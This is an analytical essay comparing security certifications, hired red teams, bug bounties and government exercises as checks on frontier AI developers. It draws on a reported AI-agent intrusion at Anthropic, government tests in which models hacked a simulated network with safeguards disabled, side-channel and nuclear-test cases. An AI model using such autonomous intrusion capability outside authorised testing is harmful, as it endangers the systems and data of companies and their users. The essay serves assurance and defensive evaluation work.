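The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out its safety commitments, called for periodic, broadly scoped tests by independent expert red teams as part of the security for its more capable models. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of any such tests. It has also paid bounties of up to $25,000 for jailbreaks, but those test how a model behaves, not how well the company guards it.

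Google has an internal red team that attacks the whole company. In the documentary series *Hacking Google* (2022), its members described mailing plasma globes to colleagues as gifts. The globes drew power from a computer's USB port and gave the team a way into Google's network, where it was looking for designs for the Google Glass headset. Google's main bug bounty has offered up to $151,515 since 2024. In October 2025 the company opened a separate bounty for its AI products, which pays up to $30,000 and excludes jailbreaks.

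### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government agencies and companies, carried out the best-documented recent attack on a developer by outside testers. The developer had not commissioned the attack. Cathedral was a few months old in October 2026, and its four founders had worked for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

According to 凤凰网, Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic through commercial software that it and many other companies use for administration and sales. This took under 12 hours, though that figure seems to leave out the days Cathedral first spent failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

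*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the salary data the agents reached came with details of job offers, and that the staff chat about advanced models was on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic described the affected systems as a limited set used for sales, human resources and IT. These systems also held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations with its model Claude, its weights or its code.

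The Slack messages may be the most worrying part, because staff chatting about advanced models could plausibly have described a training method. Neither company has published what the messages contained.

Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access, then disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix. It also informed federal officials. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Cathedral notified the suppliers but withheld their names from the public for security reasons.

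Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules and disclosed everything it did. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings mean for national security, while Cathedral maintains that its handling of data followed best practice. News reports disagree about the type of programme. 凤凰网 calls it a bug bounty, while Chowdhary calls it a vulnerability disclosure programme, which normally sets rules for testing and reporting without promising payment.

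Neither side has identified the rule that Cathedral supposedly broke. Cathedral may have gone too far after getting in, since reading salary details and staff chat seems to go beyond proving that a flaw exists. But if it had stopped at the first system, Anthropic would have learned much less about what an intruder could reach. A red team's contract would have set beforehand how far the testers could go.

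Both companies also have reasons to describe the events in their own favor. Anthropic has customers to reassure. Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and has contracts with three federal agencies. The Pentagon had barred Anthropic from federal systems earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

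The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. He thought the researchers had found a major problem. He also thought that outside software connected to internal systems is difficult for every company to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better.

### AI agents and the price of an attack

A red team of several experts working for weeks can cost a company tens of thousands of dollars, and often much more, so most companies commission one only occasionally. AI agents could make attacks cheap enough to run every day.

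In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network's designers had analysed the likely threats, reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The institute put the median cost at $168 in an accompanying blog post. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated technical fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model included for comparison, failed every time.

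The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, so the models didn't have to avoid detection. A setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended, which made the test a little like an assumed breach. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the public from using these models for hacking. This is realistic for a developer testing itself, which can switch off its own models' safeguards, but less so for a criminal with an ordinary account.

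Even so, models improved very quickly within the year. The AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish an easier 32-step network, but in only 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average. That network also had no active defenders.

Tests on real products show similar gains. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite, so some attacks may still need human experts.

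Unlike these results, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the cost of agents with that of human testers. On a live university network of about 8,000 machines, the study's AI system came second against ten professionals. One version of the system cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a human tester. The system also raised more false alarms than the humans did. The models in the study are now a year out of date.

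At $168 a run, a developer could attack a copy of its network every working day for about $42,000 a year. That would cover the model but not building a realistic copy, supervising the agents or checking their findings. Running the agents on live systems would make the copy unnecessary, but an agent could crash a service or move secrets somewhere unsafe.

Checking findings and fixing the flaws may become the main expense. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after receiving large numbers of worthless reports written with AI. Brockman calls producing more findings that need human validation an "anti-goal" for OpenAI, which helps explain why the Defense Factory reproduces each flaw before giving it to an engineer.

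Attacks are becoming cheaper for criminals as well. 凤凰网 reports that hackers broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with help from Claude. A $168 run would be well within the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest class of attacker, although a hobbyist would first need a comparable model without safeguards. If attacks at that price become common, a developer that tests itself once a year will leave new mistakes open to attack for months.

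### What attacks find that lists miss

Any serious security standard would cover suppliers. An assessor checking whether Anthropic reviewed its business software might well have found that it did, but Cathedral's agents found the particular product with the flaw and showed what an intruder could reach through it. A standard can also require staff to be careful with unfamiliar devices, but it takes an inventive attacker to find out whether they are still careful when the device arrives as a present, as Google's plasma globes did.

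Attacks also test how people respond under pressure. An auditor can confirm that alerts exist and that somebody is on duty to read them, but a red team can find out whether that person takes an odd alert seriously at night, and whether a manager will disconnect an expensive training cluster on a suspicion. In the Cathedral case, Anthropic's monitoring caught "some" of the activity and its staff shut it down the same day, which is partial evidence of how they respond that a review of written procedures could not have provided.

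Continuous testing also suits companies whose systems change every week. If an engineer gives the wrong group access to a storage system on Tuesday, an automated attack could find the mistake on Wednesday, while an annual assessor might never see it. Frequent attacks can also check repairs. For instance, when Anthropic switched the affected business software back on, it could have had testers try the same path and its variations again.

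An attack that extracts the dummy file is also harder for executives to dismiss than an auditor's finding, whose importance they can debate for months.

Outsiders benefit from this testing only if they learn the results, which the company usually controls. Cathedral's findings became public after the Washington Post reviewed its draft report. SpecterOps has been attacking OpenAI under contract since at least March 2025, but neither company appears to have published how far the attacks got.

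## How much does a pass prove, and for how long?

Suppose a red team tries four times in a year to copy a developer's dummy weights and fails every time. A customer would want to know how likely a fifth attempt is to succeed. A simple calculation puts an upper limit on that chance if every attempt has the same probability of success, regardless of how the others turn out.

### What failed attacks can rule out

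If each attempt has an unknown chance q of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)^n. Statisticians usually reject values of q so high that n straight failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left is the 95 percent upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failed attacks in a row | Upper bound on the next attack's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
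| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |

After four failed attacks, the customer still can't rule out that the next one has a better than even chance of succeeding. That bound is a worst case. Someone who began by treating every possible chance of success as equally likely would estimate the chance at about 17 percent after four failures and 7 percent after twelve. But real attackers can try more than once. If each attack had a 22 percent chance of succeeding, at least one of the next twelve would succeed 95 percent of the time.

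A developer that had AI agents attack a copy of its network every working day could record 250 failed attacks in a year. That would lower the bound to 1.2 percent if the attacks were independent, but copies of one model tend to try the same things, as do members of one red team. If twelve attacks are three different attacks repeated four times each, with the same result every time, then n is 3 and the bound rises from 22 to 63 percent. The developer also changes its systems, so a failed attack in January is weak evidence about a storage system built in June. Dependence between attacks can occasionally help, because a team that learns from its failures makes a stronger attempt each time.

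The test attacks also have to be comparable to the one that worries the customer. In the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have given a bound on the chance that Sol's next attempt would succeed, but no bound for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose attacks always succeeded. The same applies to a human attacker who has a zero-day that the testers lack.

The formula suits an auditor's sampling better. Suppose an auditor picks 25 former employees at random and finds that the company closed all their accounts on time. Random selection makes independence a fair assumption, so the company probably closed no more than about 11 percent of accounts late. If 200 people left that year, the company could still have closed roughly 20 accounts late, any one of which might be enough for an attacker.

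### How long a new flaw stays open

Even a well-founded pass describes the systems only as they were when tested. Suppose a developer runs a check every T months, and each check has probability p of finding a particular flaw. If an engineer introduces the flaw at a random moment, the next check is T/2 months away on average. Finding the flaw takes 1/p checks on average, which adds 1/p − 1 intervals of T months after the first check. The flaw therefore goes undetected for an average of T(1/p − 1/2) months.

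The detection rates below are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured them at an AI developer.

| Flaw | Check | p | Average time open | Chance it is still open after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Yearly audit | 0.9 | 7.3 months | 10% |
| Misconfiguration | Monthly attack | 0.3 | 2.8 months | 1% |
| Structural flaw | Yearly inspection | 0.5 | 18 months | 50% |
| Structural flaw | Monthly attack | 0.02 | 49.5 months | 78% |
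| Flaw that neither can find | Either | 0 | No limit | 100% |

A misconfiguration might let the wrong group of employees read a storage system. An auditor who compares permissions with the company's policy would probably notice this, while a red team might well take another route and miss it. Monthly attacks still leave the flaw open for less time because they happen so much more often. Even a perfect yearly audit would leave it open for six months on average, and monthly attacks do better if each has more than about a 15 percent chance of finding it.

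A structural flaw is a design flaw, such as a chip that lets the host computer read protected memory. An inspector who reviews the design documents once a year might find it half the time. A red team that attacks monthly would seldom look there, and would need a better than 5.4 percent chance of finding the flaw in each attack to match the inspector.

A flaw that neither certification nor continuous attack testing can find stays open until an outside researcher reports it, the company replaces the equipment for another reason, or someone notices a thief using it.

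These results depend mostly on why a check misses a flaw. The formula assumes that misses are due to chance, so every attempt is equally likely to find the flaw. On that assumption, running the attack with the 2 percent detection rate daily instead of monthly would cut the exposure from 49.5 months to 49.5 days. But if the testers miss the chip flaw because they lack the equipment to find it, their detection rate is zero and daily attacks won't help.

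An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose the monthly attack finds half of all misconfigurations 55 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. The average is still 30 percent, but the expected exposure rises from 2.8 months to 10.4, which is longer than under the yearly audit. The audit is less sensitive to this variation because its detection rate is high. If it finds half the misconfigurations every time and the rest 80 percent of the time, its expected exposure rises only from 7.3 months to 7.5.

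The formula also stops at discovery, so it leaves out the repair, which for a structural flaw can last longer than the search.

### Flaws in products that passed

Common Criteria's national bodies publish their certificates, which allows a large test of how much evaluators miss. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. Their software compared each product's name, maker and version with the National Vulnerability Database, an American public list of known flaws. When they checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, 89 percent were correct.

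Researchers found at least one known flaw for 88 of the active certificates and 274 of the archived ones, or about 7 percent overall. The true share is probably higher, because their software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and the smart card industry seldom reports its flaws there.

About 41 percent of the flaws were public before the product received its certificate, and the rest became public afterwards. A certificate covers a fixed version, so any flaw discovered later in that version was already there when the laboratory passed it. A pass can therefore lose value even if the product doesn't change, because people learn new ways to break it.

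Not all these flaws were the evaluators' mistakes. The software could not identify which parts of a product the laboratory had examined, and some flaws will have been in parts it had not. Janovsky and colleagues give the example of a network camera that was certified on the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. A customer who put the camera on an ordinary office network would have had very little assurance about its most exposed part.

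Stricter evaluation seems to reduce the severity of a product's known flaws more than their number. The correlation between a product's assurance level and its number of known flaws was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the correlation with their average severity was −0.28. For the depth of the vulnerability analysis, the step that includes penetration testing, the correlations were −0.08 and −0.34. These associations are modest, and different kinds of products seek different levels, so they don't show that the extra scrutiny caused the improvement. Popular products may also have more known flaws because more people examine them.

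Customers can't rely on the certificate being withdrawn when someone finds a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues identified 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, which suggests that they were withdrawn early. Only two of the products they covered had a publicly known flaw.

News of a flaw can also reach customers slowly, because many certified products contain other certified products. In 2017, researchers discovered ROCA, a flaw in the German chip maker Infineon's software for generating encryption keys. Janovsky and colleagues' tool linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. An Austrian company's memo about the flaw went to all EU members in June 2017, but it named two products that Estonia's identity cards didn't use. The cards used a different certified chip that ran the same faulty software, and the Estonian government learned only in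 September that they were affected, shortly before an election with online voting.

### EUCLEAK and about 80 evaluations

Infineon's chips also provide the clearest evidence that repeated passes may not be independent. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw in Infineon's secure elements, small chips that store secret keys and should protect them even when a thief is holding the chip. Passports, computers and YubiKeys (small devices people use to log in) contain such chips. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

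When one of these chips signs a message, it picks a new random number and performs a calculation called modular inversion on it. Anyone who learns that number can work out the chip's permanent secret key from the signature. Infineon had disguised the number by multiplying it by a second random number, but the second number was short enough to guess. Roche recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals and found that how long each step of the calculation took depended on the disguised number. An attacker could combine these timings with guesses at the second number to recover the first number and then the key, and use the key to build a working copy of the YubiKey.

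The attack requires a few minutes with the opened device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. Roche therefore still advised people to use an affected YubiKey rather than none. Germany's online identity card also contains the affected chips but is not vulnerable, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*.

The 80 evaluations covered successive versions of related chips and software, so they prove less than 80 independent attacks would. Two closely related chip models alone received seven certificates between 2015 and 2024. If the evaluations had been independent attacks by people as capable as Roche, they would have put the upper bound on the next attack's chance of success below 4 percent. The evaluators may also have shared an assumption with the wider research community, since Roche quotes a 2020 paper that describes this inversion method as safe because nobody had published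 an attack on it. Another 80 evaluations based on the same assumption would probably have missed the flaw too.

Roche also had more time than an evaluator usually gets. A red team on a three-month contract would have had to report that it found nothing. The project began in early 2022, stopped for about a year, resumed, and ended in apparent failure in summer 2023. Roche reopened it in early 2024 and had a working attack on a YubiKey by 5 April.

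### When a patch voids the certificate

A product can lose its certificate when the vendor fixes a flaw, because the patch creates a version that the laboratory hasn't evaluated. Unless the national body accepts the change as minor, the vendor needs a new evaluation, which can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Janovsky and colleagues.

Roche told Infineon about EUCLEAK on 19 April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch by 26 July. As far as Roche knew, the patched software had still not been certified by 3 September. A customer whose rules required certified software would therefore have had to keep the vulnerable version. In most products, the chip's software can't be updated after sale, so that customer would have had to keep it anyway.

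Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, was already replacing Infineon's software with its own and released the new version on 6 May. YubiKeys with older software remain vulnerable. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025), an account of reproducing the attack for the security firm NCC Group, confirms that those with the new version or later are not.

Patches are worth evaluating because they can leave the flaw in place or add a new one. Infineon offered Roche a chip with the patched software, but Roche declined because the fix would be hard to verify without the source code, which a Common Criteria laboratory would have.

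The existing procedure for minor changes doesn't always lead to a quick repair. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 certificate updates for products found to have a flaw after certification. One fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the laboratory passed the product. Another apparently left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that customers would keep it switched off. Several dismissed flaws as outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasons in a document the public can't read.

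A frontier developer would run into this conflict constantly. If it learns of a zero-day in the software that serves its models, it should install a fix the same day. A certificate tied to one exact version would penalise it for installing the fix, particularly if a government contract required the certificate. A better rule would let the developer install security fixes immediately and set a deadline for testing them. Brundage and colleagues would go further and attach conditions to every audit finding, so that a finding lapses when its conditions no longer hold.

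### Companies that pass and then lapse

By contrast, the payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies that handle card payments to install critical patches within a month, so a company can fall out of compliance by failing to patch. In 2023, about a quarter of the companies in Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) failed the patching requirement.

Large companies have to validate their compliance every year. Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses compliance, collects results from interim checks done several months before the annual assessment. Nearly all the companies had passed an earlier assessment, so the interim checks show how many had kept up their security.

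| Year | Companies meeting every requirement at the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

If the interim check came eight months after the last pass and companies lapsed at a steady rate, half would have lapsed within about nine months at the 2016 rate and about three months at the 2023 rate. The 2023 figure is less reliable. Verizon suggests that the move to a new version of the standard distracted companies that year, and the year's percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 65 companies. The sample also isn't random, because it comes from the clients of six assessment firms.

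Most lapses were also small. On average, companies had 95.5 percent of the required controls in place in 2023. The standard contained 252 detailed requirements, and a company that missed one counted as non-compliant. If each requirement had a 99 percent chance of being met, independently of the others, only 8 percent of companies would meet them all. We should therefore expect few companies to comply fully with any long list, even if they are careful. It matters how serious the missing items are, and in 2023 the largest gap was in scans for known vulnerabilities.

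Some companies may never have been as secure as their pass implied. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report* explains that a pass means only that the assessor found no evidence of non-compliance during the assessment period, typically a week or two. According to Digital Transactions, Verizon's 2015 report stated that the result covers only the sites, devices and systems that the assessor sampled. A company can prepare for those weeks and relax afterwards, which an interim check would record as a lapse.

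### Was any breached company compliant?

In April 2008 an assessor certified Heartland Payment Systems, a large American card processor, as compliant with PCI DSS. Attackers broke in that year and planted software that exposed card numbers. After Heartland disclosed the breach in January 2009, a spokesperson pointed to the certification and said that Visa was reviewing it (CU Times, 2009). Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, according to Electronic Payments International. Heartland passed a new assessment that spring and was due to return to the list on 4 May (Dissent, 2009, *Heartland Payment Systems Returns to Visa’s List of PCI DSS Validated Service*).

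Visa insisted that the standard worked, saying in a statement quoted in Dissent's *Pointer* (2009) that reviews of past breaches had found no company in full compliance when the breach occurred. Heartland and another processor, RBS WorldPay, claimed to have been compliant. Neither side was impartial, since Visa had helped create the standard and the processors wanted to avoid blame. *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009) reports that the blogger asked the body that runs the standard whether a company could ever count as compliant if its firewall had failed to protect card data, but had received only an automatic reply.

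If the answer is no, Visa's claim is true by definition and is not evidence of how well the standard works. Even without such a rule, investigators who check a breached company against hundreds of requirements will nearly always find one that it did not meet.

Some evidence supports Visa's position. Verizon investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found no company that had been fully compliant at the time. Among companies in its ordinary interim checks, the rate of full compliance never fell below 11.1 percent between 2012 and 2016. If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, and investigators were no stricter than assessors, about 33 of the 300 should have been compliant. Finding none suggests that compliance helps, that investigators look harder after a breach, or both, but we can't tell which from Verizon's numbers.

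Visa's own later findings show that a past pass guaranteed little. *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (Jones and Chan, 2015), a Visa review of investigations into breaches at American merchants, found that most of the large merchants had completed validation before the breach, but their systems no longer matched what the assessor had described, or perhaps never had. None of the small merchants had completed validation, which is consistent with the standard having some value but doesn't prove that it does.

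The same argument could follow a theft of model weights. The certifier would say that the developer must have lapsed, the developer would point to its certificate, and outsiders would be unable to tell whether the standard, the assessment or the developer had failed. To settle this, a certifier could keep a dated copy of the machine settings and access records it relied on, so investigators could compare them with the systems the thief got through. It could also specify in advance which kinds of theft the requirements should prevent, so it couldn't blame every theft on a requirement the developer had missed.

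## Which is harder to turn into paperwork?

Companies learn what satisfies the people who check them, and a check can then drift into paperwork capture, where it produces documents or passes without improving security. For example, the DOE Office of Inspector General, which investigates the US Department of Energy, found that some of the department's guards had signed attendance rosters for refresher training they never received.

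An attack looks harder to fake than a certification, because the testers either copy the dummy weights or they don't. But a company can influence who attacks, which systems they may target, when they do it and who reads the report. The ratings below are rough judgements that assume the developer hires its own assessors and red teams, as developers usually do.

| Form of capture | Certificate | Hired red team | Bug bounty | Government exercise |
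|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and paying the checker | High | High | Low: attackers choose themselves | Low for one company, but an industry can lobby |
| Narrowing the scope | High | High | High | Medium: the state may avoid tests that too many would fail |
| Preparing for the date | High | Medium: low if nobody leaks the date | Low: there is no date | High if the state gives notice |
| Writing documents to fit the list | High | Medium: testers can play down findings | Low | Medium |
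| Controlling what is published | Medium: the certificate is public but the details often aren't | High | Medium: outsiders can talk, at some legal risk | High: results are often secret |

### Picking and paying the checker

A Common Criteria laboratory works for the vendor whose product it tests. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, argue that vendors will therefore want a laboratory that asks few questions or finishes quickly. The national body can withdraw a laboratory's licence if its standards slip, but Murdoch and his colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost one. Laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

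The Orange Book, an American predecessor of Common Criteria, avoided this conflict because the NSA evaluated products itself. Its ratings could still mislead people, because an independent evaluator adds little if the requirements are weak. The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) quotes a panelist who said of products that reached C2, one of the lower levels, that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

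Privacy seals for websites show what can happen when the certifier hardly checks. In the 2000s an organisation called TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year for its seal and relied mostly on the sites' self-assessments. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites for spam, spyware and other hazards. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others.

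A seal should increase a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites are. In Edelman's data, 0.17 percent of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal and 0.38 percent of the untrustworthy ones did. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the seal disproportionately attracted untrustworthy sites and TRUSTe didn't check them well enough to keep them out.

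TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an earlier version circulated. It replied that about 12 percent of applicants never earned the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. The finding and the reply could both be true, because a site can improve its privacy policy and still send its users hundreds of emails a week, which TRUSTe's rules allowed but SiteAdvisor counted against it. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

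A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy, although with so few sites this could be luck. It later closed to new applicants, apparently because not enough sites had joined.

Edelman's result probably wouldn't fully apply to frontier AI, where there are few developers and their largest customers can ask hard questions. A more likely problem is that several certifiers would compete for those developers, and the developer with the worst security would choose the most lenient certifier.

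A hired red team has the same reason to please its client. There is little public evidence about commercial red teams, but security tests at American nuclear power plants are a close parallel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the plants' guards with mock armed assaults, in which the attackers try to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe and pretend to destroy it.

In the 1990s, nuclear plants supplied the mock attackers for their own security tests, according to GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003). They used managers, off-duty guards and guards from other plants. None had training in terrorist tactics, and some may have wanted the defenders to win.

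After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC wanted a better attacking force. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes the selection. Industry representatives opposed a single national team because they feared it would become more skilled than the attackers that plants had to be able to stop. The Department of Energy offered to supply a team, but NRC staff left the offer out of the options they sent to the commissioners. The commissioners gave the job to the industry. Its lobbying group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, then hired Wackenhut, which already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants.

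Wackenhut could have gone easy on its own guards or been harder than usual on those of its competitors. The NRC pointed out that the firm knew how plants organise their security, but acknowledged that people might see a conflict of interest. The industry promised that the head of the attacking force would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the firm would recruit attackers from plants it didn't guard as well as those it did, and that nobody would attack their own plant. These promises were voluntary, so the NRC couldn't enforce them, and the Nuclear Energy Institute had no way to verify the first.

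The inspector general's staff watched three exercises and saw no sign of cheating, but could not rule out that Wackenhut's attackers and guards shared information. NRC inspectors chose the targets, approved the attack plans and watched the fighting, which probably helped more than the promises did. A frontier developer would face a similar conflict if the firm that monitors its networks also sold it a red team.

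Bug bounties mostly avoid this problem, because the company can't choose who looks for flaws, and bounty hunters don't issue a verdict that it could buy.

### When the state does the testing

A single company would find it hard to buy off a government tester, but an industry can lobby against the tests. Lyman (2026) reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* that by 1998 mock attackers had won at 27 of the 57 nuclear plants tested. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which advocates stricter nuclear security.

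The NRC cancelled the exercises that year. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) reports that an official cited a shrinking budget and doubts about the agency's legal authority. But the programme cost the agency only about $90,000 a year, while preparing for one exercise could cost a plant between $140,000 and $800,000. Some of the agency's own security specialists accused it of giving in to the industry. The NRC brought the exercises back after staff took their concerns to the press, according to Lyman.

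In 2005 Congress required the NRC to hold an exercise at every plant at least once every three years. But Lyman reports that in April 2026 the commissioners agreed that by 2028 the plants would run the exercises themselves while the NRC observes. The industry had proposed much the same thing before 2001. A government exercise programme for AI developers could face similar pressure, particularly if its results were embarrassing, and the nuclear case suggests that even a law may not protect it permanently.

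### Narrowing the scope

Murdoch and colleagues describe a certified device that failed because its certificate covered the wrong part. Banks stored encryption keys in the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant box. It passed at the highest level of FIPS 140, a government standard for such devices, and anyone who tried to open it had to get past wire mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation left out the IBM software that decided what users could do with the keys.

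That software was supposed to stop any single person from extracting an important key. It would release a strong key only after encrypting it with another strong key. Each strong key had two halves. For compatibility with older systems, the box could also make short keys, each as long as one half. An attacker could find a short key by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.

An attacker could therefore ask the box for two short keys, work out both, and join them to make one strong key. The software accepted the combined key because it never checked that the two halves belonged together. The attacker could then have the box encrypt its other keys with this one and decrypt them all outside the box, where the wire mesh and X-ray detectors could not protect them.

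A developer could make the same mistake with model weights. Suppose an assessor certifies the locked servers that hold them, but not the software that controls which employees can request a copy. The certificate would be accurate, but a single engineer might still be able to take the model.

Murdoch and colleagues trace part of this problem to a distinction in the Ware Report, a 1970 study for the Pentagon on protecting classified information in shared computers. The report called for certifying a system's design and then each installation, including the procedures of the organisation running it, but Common Criteria certifies only the design.

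Attack tests can also leave out the hardest attacks. The NRC defined the strongest attackers a nuclear plant had to withstand, including their numbers, weapons and tactics, but its exercises in the 1990s never used all of those capabilities. The official in charge told GAO that a full test would have been too rigorous, because too many attacks would have succeeded and the programme might have been shut down. Plants could therefore pass without facing the attack the rules required them to stop, and the regulator had a reason not to make the tests harder.

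A developer can narrow a hired red team's task through the rules of engagement, and the rules of a bounty usually exclude more. But bounty rules are normally public, so outsiders can see what the developer left out.

### Preparing for the date

Companies that handle payment cards often fall out of compliance between assessments, and some may have fixed problems only for the assessor. The NRC gave nuclear plants up to 12 months' notice of mock assaults, and many plants similarly used the time to add guards, fences and defensive positions, or to train the guards who would take part. GAO reviewed the reports on all 80 exercises from 1991 to 2001.

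| Defences, according to the exercise report | Exercises | Attackers won at least once | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened for the exercise | 45 | 10 | 22% |
| As in the plant's normal security plan | 35 | 19 | 54% |
| All | 80 | 29 | 36% |

Plants that prepared failed less than half as often. Some of the difference may be due to better managers, who would have been more likely both to prepare and to run a secure plant anyway.

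The reports also understated the preparation. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 exercises used more guards than the security plan called for, by an average of 80 percent. If so, at most 28 of the 80 exercises used normal numbers of guards, so at least 7 of the 35 in the table's second row had extra guards. The failure rate with truly normal defences could therefore have been higher than 54 percent.

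These figures don't fit well with Lyman's. If 27 of the first 57 plants failed and there were 29 failures in all, then only 2 of the later 23 exercises failed. Either the plants improved very quickly or the two counts define failure differently.

Some of this preparation was useful. David Orrik, who ran the exercises for the NRC, wrote that security managers had admitted they couldn't justify the cost of regular training without the prospect of another visit. The security manager at California's San Onofre plant told the Los Angeles Times that the NRC's team had improved the plant's defences and that its own drills were like practice sessions by comparison.

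But after an exercise, a plant could send the extra guards home, because the NRC could hold it only to its security plan, which didn't include them. The Department of Energy also gave its nuclear sites advance notice, but required them to add any improvements to their permanent plans, and its inspectors returned to check. A certifier or red team could impose the same rule on an AI developer that hired extra security analysts just before a test.

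Keeping the date secret helps only if the details stay secret too. On 26 June 2003 the guards at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium, faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious.

Two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before the test, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Both denied that this had affected their actions. But the simulations contained events that would have let them recognize which attack was starting, and the inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

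The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors at Y-12 and nearby sites. Several described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s, under a series of contractors. They said guards had learned in advance which building and wall the attackers would choose, and had parked trucks nearby to use as cover. Managers had swapped in their best people. Some guards had disabled the sensors that registered simulated gunshots, by removing the batteries or covering the sensors with mud, tape or Vaseline.

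The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support it, and the two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking test details.

Wackenhut, whose subsidiary ran the guard force at Y-12 from 2000, helped plan the tests its guards took. A developer's control group could leak in the same way if it included anyone whose bonus depended on the result. The manager at Y-12 noticed the problem only because there was a prediction to compare with the outcome. A developer could easily do the same by having someone outside the security team write down, before each exercise, how far they expect the attackers to get.

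Y-12 had the same kind of trouble nine years later. In July 2012 three peace activists broke into the site, and the department sent inspectors to test the guards. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) covers what happened to that test. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government had emailed it to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It eventually reached the guards, who treated it as a "training aid". They told investigators they hadn't noticed the heading identifying it as a test key.

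A bug bounty has no date to prepare for. Daily automated attacks would also be hard to prepare for, since a developer would have to keep up the extra effort all year.

### Writing documents to fit the list

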